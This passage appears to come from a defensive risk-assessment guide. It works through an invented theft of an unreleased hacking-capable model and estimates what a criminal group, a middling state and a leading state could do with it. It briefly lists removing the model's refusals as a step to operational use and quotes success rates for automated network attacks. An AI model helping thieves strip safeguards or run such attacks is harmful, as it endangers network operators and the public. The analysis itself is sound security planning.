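In this invented case, a thief copied the example model 60 days before the developer noticed. The developer had not released the model, which is strong at hacking and six months ahead of the best open-weight models. Nobody knows yet who the thief is or whether they also took the inference code. The assessor therefore works through the case three times, for a criminal group with 16 rented accelerators, a middling state with 2,000 and a leading state with 200,000.

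| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 2 trillion parameters, 100 billion active, 2 terabytes | Assumption |
| Lead over open-weight models | 180 days, counted from the theft | Assumption |
| Lead over the leading state's own unreleased models | 120 days | Assumption |
| Discovery | 60 days after the theft | Assumption |
| Chance that the inference code went too | 50% | Assumption |
| Training data | The developer filtered out dangerous biology | Assumption |
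| Output tokens per accelerator per day | 2.5 million in a set of 16, 17 million in larger sets | Earlier result |
| Output tokens per long task | 1 million | Earlier assumption |
| Time to operational use, criminal group | 10 to 88 days | Earlier result, mostly judgement |
| Time to operational use, middling state | 14 to 120 days | Assumption |
| Time to operational use, leading state | 12 to 129 days | Earlier result, mostly judgement |

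The assumed lead of six months is within the range of 4 to 7 months that AISI measured for hacking. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, a six-month lead would let the stolen model handle tasks about 2.4 times as long as the best open-weight model could. Two models released later beat the trend, so the difference may be larger.

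### Work per day and period of advantage

Two formulas combine most of these inputs:

> tasks per day = accelerators × output tokens per accelerator per day ÷ output tokens per task

> period of advantage = lead − time to operational use

The criminal group can run 40 long tasks a day (16 × 2.5 million ÷ 1 million) and has between 92 and 170 days before open-weight models catch up. The middling state can run about 35,000 tasks a day for 60 to 166 days. The leading state can run 3.5 million a day once it has the model on all its chips, but its advantage lasts at most 108 days and may be zero, because if it is slow, its own models will catch up before it has used the stolen one.

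It is easy to put the wrong number of tokens into the first formula. The AI Security Institute (AISI) allows up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at its 32-step network attack, counting input, output and reasoning together (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). An agent sends its growing history back to the model at every turn, and in real coding sessions the system takes most of each request from a cache instead of computing it again (SemiAnalysis, *Kimi K3 2.8T — GB300 NVL72 vs H200*). AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.6 at roughly $85, or 85 cents per million tokens. That price is too low for much of the text to have been new.

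If 2% of an attempt's 100 million tokens are new output (an assumption), each attempt takes 2 million output tokens, and the criminal group can make 20 attempts a day. An assessor who counted all 100 million as output would conclude that the group could make only one attempt every two and a half days.

The thief could already make that many attempts with an open-weight model, so its gain comes from the higher success rate. Irregular's tests give a rough idea of how much one generation of models adds. Average success on complete attack workflows rose from 27% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% with GPT-6 Astra. If the open-weight and stolen models had those success rates, the criminal group's 20 daily attempts would produce about 12 successes instead of 5 under test conditions.

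GPT-6 Astra could break into the hardened Zero Energy network, but GPT-5.6 Sol could not. A thief who had only Sol, the weaker model, would probably have gained little on that network from more accelerators.

More computing helps when a model can already make progress. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Raising the budget from 10 to 50 million tokens per attempt let models solve about 8% of the tasks for the first time. The abstract of *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports a similar pattern for network attacks, with no plateau at the budgets tested. A state can therefore get somewhat better results per attempt than a criminal group with the same model. For this reason, McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results over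 a wide range of budgets. The assessor can then read the criminal group's results from the low end and the leading state's from the high end.

### Why multiplying the hurdles misleads

To use the model, the criminal group has to rent enough accelerators, get the model running correctly, remove its refusals without damaging it, and connect it to working agent software. Suppose the assessor gives the group a 60% chance of succeeding at each step. Multiplying the four chances gives 0.6⁴, or 13%.

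That multiplication is valid only if success at one hurdle says nothing about success at the next, which is unlikely when the same few engineers do all the work. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that the group has a skilled team. A skilled team clears each hurdle 95% of the time, and an unskilled one 25% of the time. The average chance at each hurdle is still 60%, but the chance of clearing all four is now:

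> 0.5 × 0.95⁴ + 0.5 × 0.25⁴ = 41%

All these probabilities are assumptions, but the threefold difference could change a decision. In the earlier example, an emergency programme of software repairs was worthwhile if the thief had more than a 20% chance of being able to use the model for attacks. The developer and the software makers would therefore start the programme at 41% but not at 13%.

The simple product also depends on how many steps the assessor divides the job into. Splitting each of the four hurdles in two and giving each part a 60% chance would cut the result to under 2%, even though nothing about the thief had changed.

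Evidence about one hurdle also changes the estimates for the others. If an informant reports that the group has rented the accelerators, the chance that it clears the other three hurdles rises to 68%, because a group that has rented them is more likely to have a skilled team. Treating the hurdles as independent would put that chance at 22%. The theft itself is weaker evidence of such a team, because breaking into a company and running a large model take different skills.

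A state with its own AI engineers is nearly certain to have the skills, so the assessor can estimate its chances directly. The assumed chances here are 90% for the middling state and 97% for the leading one.

### Stating likelihood and confidence

American intelligence agencies have a common standard for expressing such estimates, Directive 203, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) gives fixed meanings to seven terms:

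| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Confidence, unlike likelihood, describes how good the evidence and reasoning behind an estimate are, so an analyst can have high confidence that something is unlikely. To keep readers from confusing the two, the directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. It doesn't define high, moderate or low confidence. In this case, high means the estimate rests on several public tests or cases that agree, moderate means it rests on a calculation from measurements of other models, and low means it rests mostly on judgement.

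The directive also requires analysts to separate evidence from assumptions and judgements, much as Walpole's team did in 1999. They have to explain what follows if an important assumption is wrong, and name signs that would change their minds. For the criminal group, a statement in this form might read:

> The group is unlikely (about 40%) to be able to use the model for attacks before open-weight models catch up. Confidence in this judgement is low because it assumes an even chance that the group has engineers who have run large models. If the group has hired such engineers, the figure rises to about 80%.

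An assessment should give the number beside the word, because many readers would take "unlikely" as a reason to do nothing, yet 40% is twice the threshold for the repair programme. A practitioner with experience of thousands of assessments objects in The Cipher Brief that the official bands are too fine for forecasts of human behaviour, and adds that analysts rarely use them. The criticism is fair for the band from 45% to 55%. Nobody could defend choosing 41% over 46% in this case, although the directive would call the first "unlikely" and the second "roughly even". A range avoids this false precision. If the chance of a skilled team is between 30% and 70%, the group's chance of success is between 25% and 57%, and the repairs are worthwhile anywhere in that range.

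The table gives the results for all three thieves.

| Estimate | Criminal group | Middling state | Leading state | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being able to use the model | Unlikely, about 40% | Very likely, about 90% | Almost certain, about 97% | Low for the group, high for the states |
| Time from theft to operational use | 10–88 days | 14–120 days | 12–129 days | Low |
| Long tasks per day | 4–120 | 12,000–105,000 | 1.2–10.5 million | Moderate |
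| Safeguards left | Gaps in biology | Gaps in biology | Gaps it can probably fill | High for refusals, low for biology |
| Period of advantage | 92–170 days | 60–166 days | 0–108 days | Low |
| Main gain | Access to hardened networks | The same, against many targets at once | Training data and faster AI research | Moderate |

The ranges for tasks per day run from a third of the central figure to three times it, except that the group's lower limit is a tenth of the central figure because the group may have to write its own inference software. SemiAnalysis reports 70 tokens per second per H200 for Kimi K3 without tuned software, while NVIDIA lists about 600 to 1,300 for DeepSeek V4 Pro on the same chip. Software explains only part of this gap, because K3 is also larger and the test served it to about one user at a time.

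In its first weeks, the leading state might have no more capacity than the middling state. Averaging the three thieves' estimates of 40, 35,000 and 3.5 million tasks a day would not help, because the result, about 1.2 million, does not describe any of them.

### Which inputs matter to which thief

A thief's total work is its tasks per day multiplied by its period of advantage. The next table varies one input at a time and holds the others at their central values. The central value for the time to operational use is the middle of each range. Each figure is the total at the end of the input's range that favours the thief, divided by the total at the other end.

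| Input, and how far it varies | Criminal group | Middling state | Leading state | What could narrow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators: 16–64, 1,000–4,000 or 20,000–200,000 | 28 | 4 | 10 | Cloud companies' records; intelligence |
| Tokens per task: a third to three times the central figure | 9 | 9 | 9 | The developer's own tests, within days |
| Inference code: missing or taken (assumed effect) | 10 | 3 | About 1 | Storage logs, within days |
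| Lead: 120–210 days, or 60–180 over the leading state's own models | 2.3 | 2.7 | From nothing to 110 days' work | Tests of open-weight models, within days; intelligence on the state's models, slowly |
| Time to operational use: full range | 1.8 | 2.8 | From nothing to 108 days' work | Evidence about the thief's engineers and plans, slowly |

The number of accelerators matters most for the criminal group. With 64 accelerators instead of 16, it could do 28 times as much work, because each chip in the larger set gets through about seven times as much. The extra chips would not cost much. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* gives a retail price of $2.05 per chip per hour, so 64 H200s would cost about $3,150 a day. The assessor should therefore treat 16 accelerators as the group's starting point and ask cloud companies to look for customers moving from two linked servers to eight.

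More work by the stolen model does not always mean more harm. Even at the low end of its estimated range, the middling state could attempt thousands of network attacks a day, which is probably more than its officers could use. Narrowing the range for tokens per task would improve the estimate but would not change any decision about hacking. The assessor learns more by finding out whether the state has started these attacks.

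For the leading state, the most important input is how good its own unreleased models are. If they are only 60 days behind, the stolen model will probably be obsolete before the state uses it, although the state could still learn something from its outputs. If they are 180 days behind, the middle estimate gives the state an advantage of nearly four months. Intelligence agencies may take months to learn how far behind the models are, so the assessor should report both results now.

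In the first few days, the developer can narrow its estimates of two inputs, the stolen model's success rate and its lead over open-weight models. AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At the average price, 100 attempts would cost about $1,000 and would check a success rate near 59% to within about ten percentage points. Running the best open-weight model on the same tasks would show how large the lead is now, but not how fast it will shrink.

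The storage logs are more urgent, because they may soon be deleted. If the developer keeps logs for 90 days, it still has a record of a theft that happened 60 days ago, but each day it loses another day of logs from before the theft. It should first stop the deletion. If the logs show that the intruder copied the weights from a machine that served the model, the 50% chance that the intruder also took the inference code should rise to nearly 100%.

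### A worst-case report and a best-estimate report

For the middling state, the same facts can produce two very different reports.

| | Worst case | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Inference code | Taken | Even chance |
| First use | Day 14, 46 days before discovery | About day 67, a week after discovery |
| Long tasks per day | 105,000 | 35,000 |
| Period of advantage | 166 days | 113 days |
| Probability | About 5% (assumption) | 39% that use began before discovery |

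If the state was equally likely to become ready on any day between 14 and 120, there is a 43% chance that it was ready by day 60. Multiplying that by its 90% chance of being able to use the model at all gives the 39%. The same method gives 26% for the criminal group and 40% for the leading state. The group's figure is probably too low, because a team skilled enough to overcome every obstacle would also be faster than average.

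The worst-case report is suited to precautions that take little effort, such as replacing passwords and telling the operators of the most important hardened networks to look for intruders who got in up to 46 days ago. ODNI's standards support including a worst case, since under them analysts should consider alternatives when improbable events could have a large effect.

The best-estimate report is for decisions about how to use limited money or staff, such as how much to spend on emergency repairs, whether to give defenders a better model early, and how many investigators to assign to cloud rentals. Under the same ODNI standards, analysts should not avoid difficult judgements to reduce the risk of being wrong, as an assessor would by delivering only the worst case.

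The repairs are a better investment than the 20% threshold suggests. If software makers start on the day of discovery, they finish 45 days later, on day 105. Users need another 60 days to install the repairs, so protection is in place by day 165. That is only 15 days before open-weight models catch up, when many people will be able to find the same flaws whether or not this thief ever used the model. If the $20 million programme would also prevent $10 million of harm from those people, the threshold falls to 10%.

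The developer may be able to warn defenders without revealing the theft. Constantin reports that after the Zero Energy results in December 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience at once, for reasons unrelated to any theft. Similar general advice could cover the stolen model's strengths without letting the thief know that the theft had been noticed. The makers of particular programs would need more than this, because they can't repair flaws without the details.
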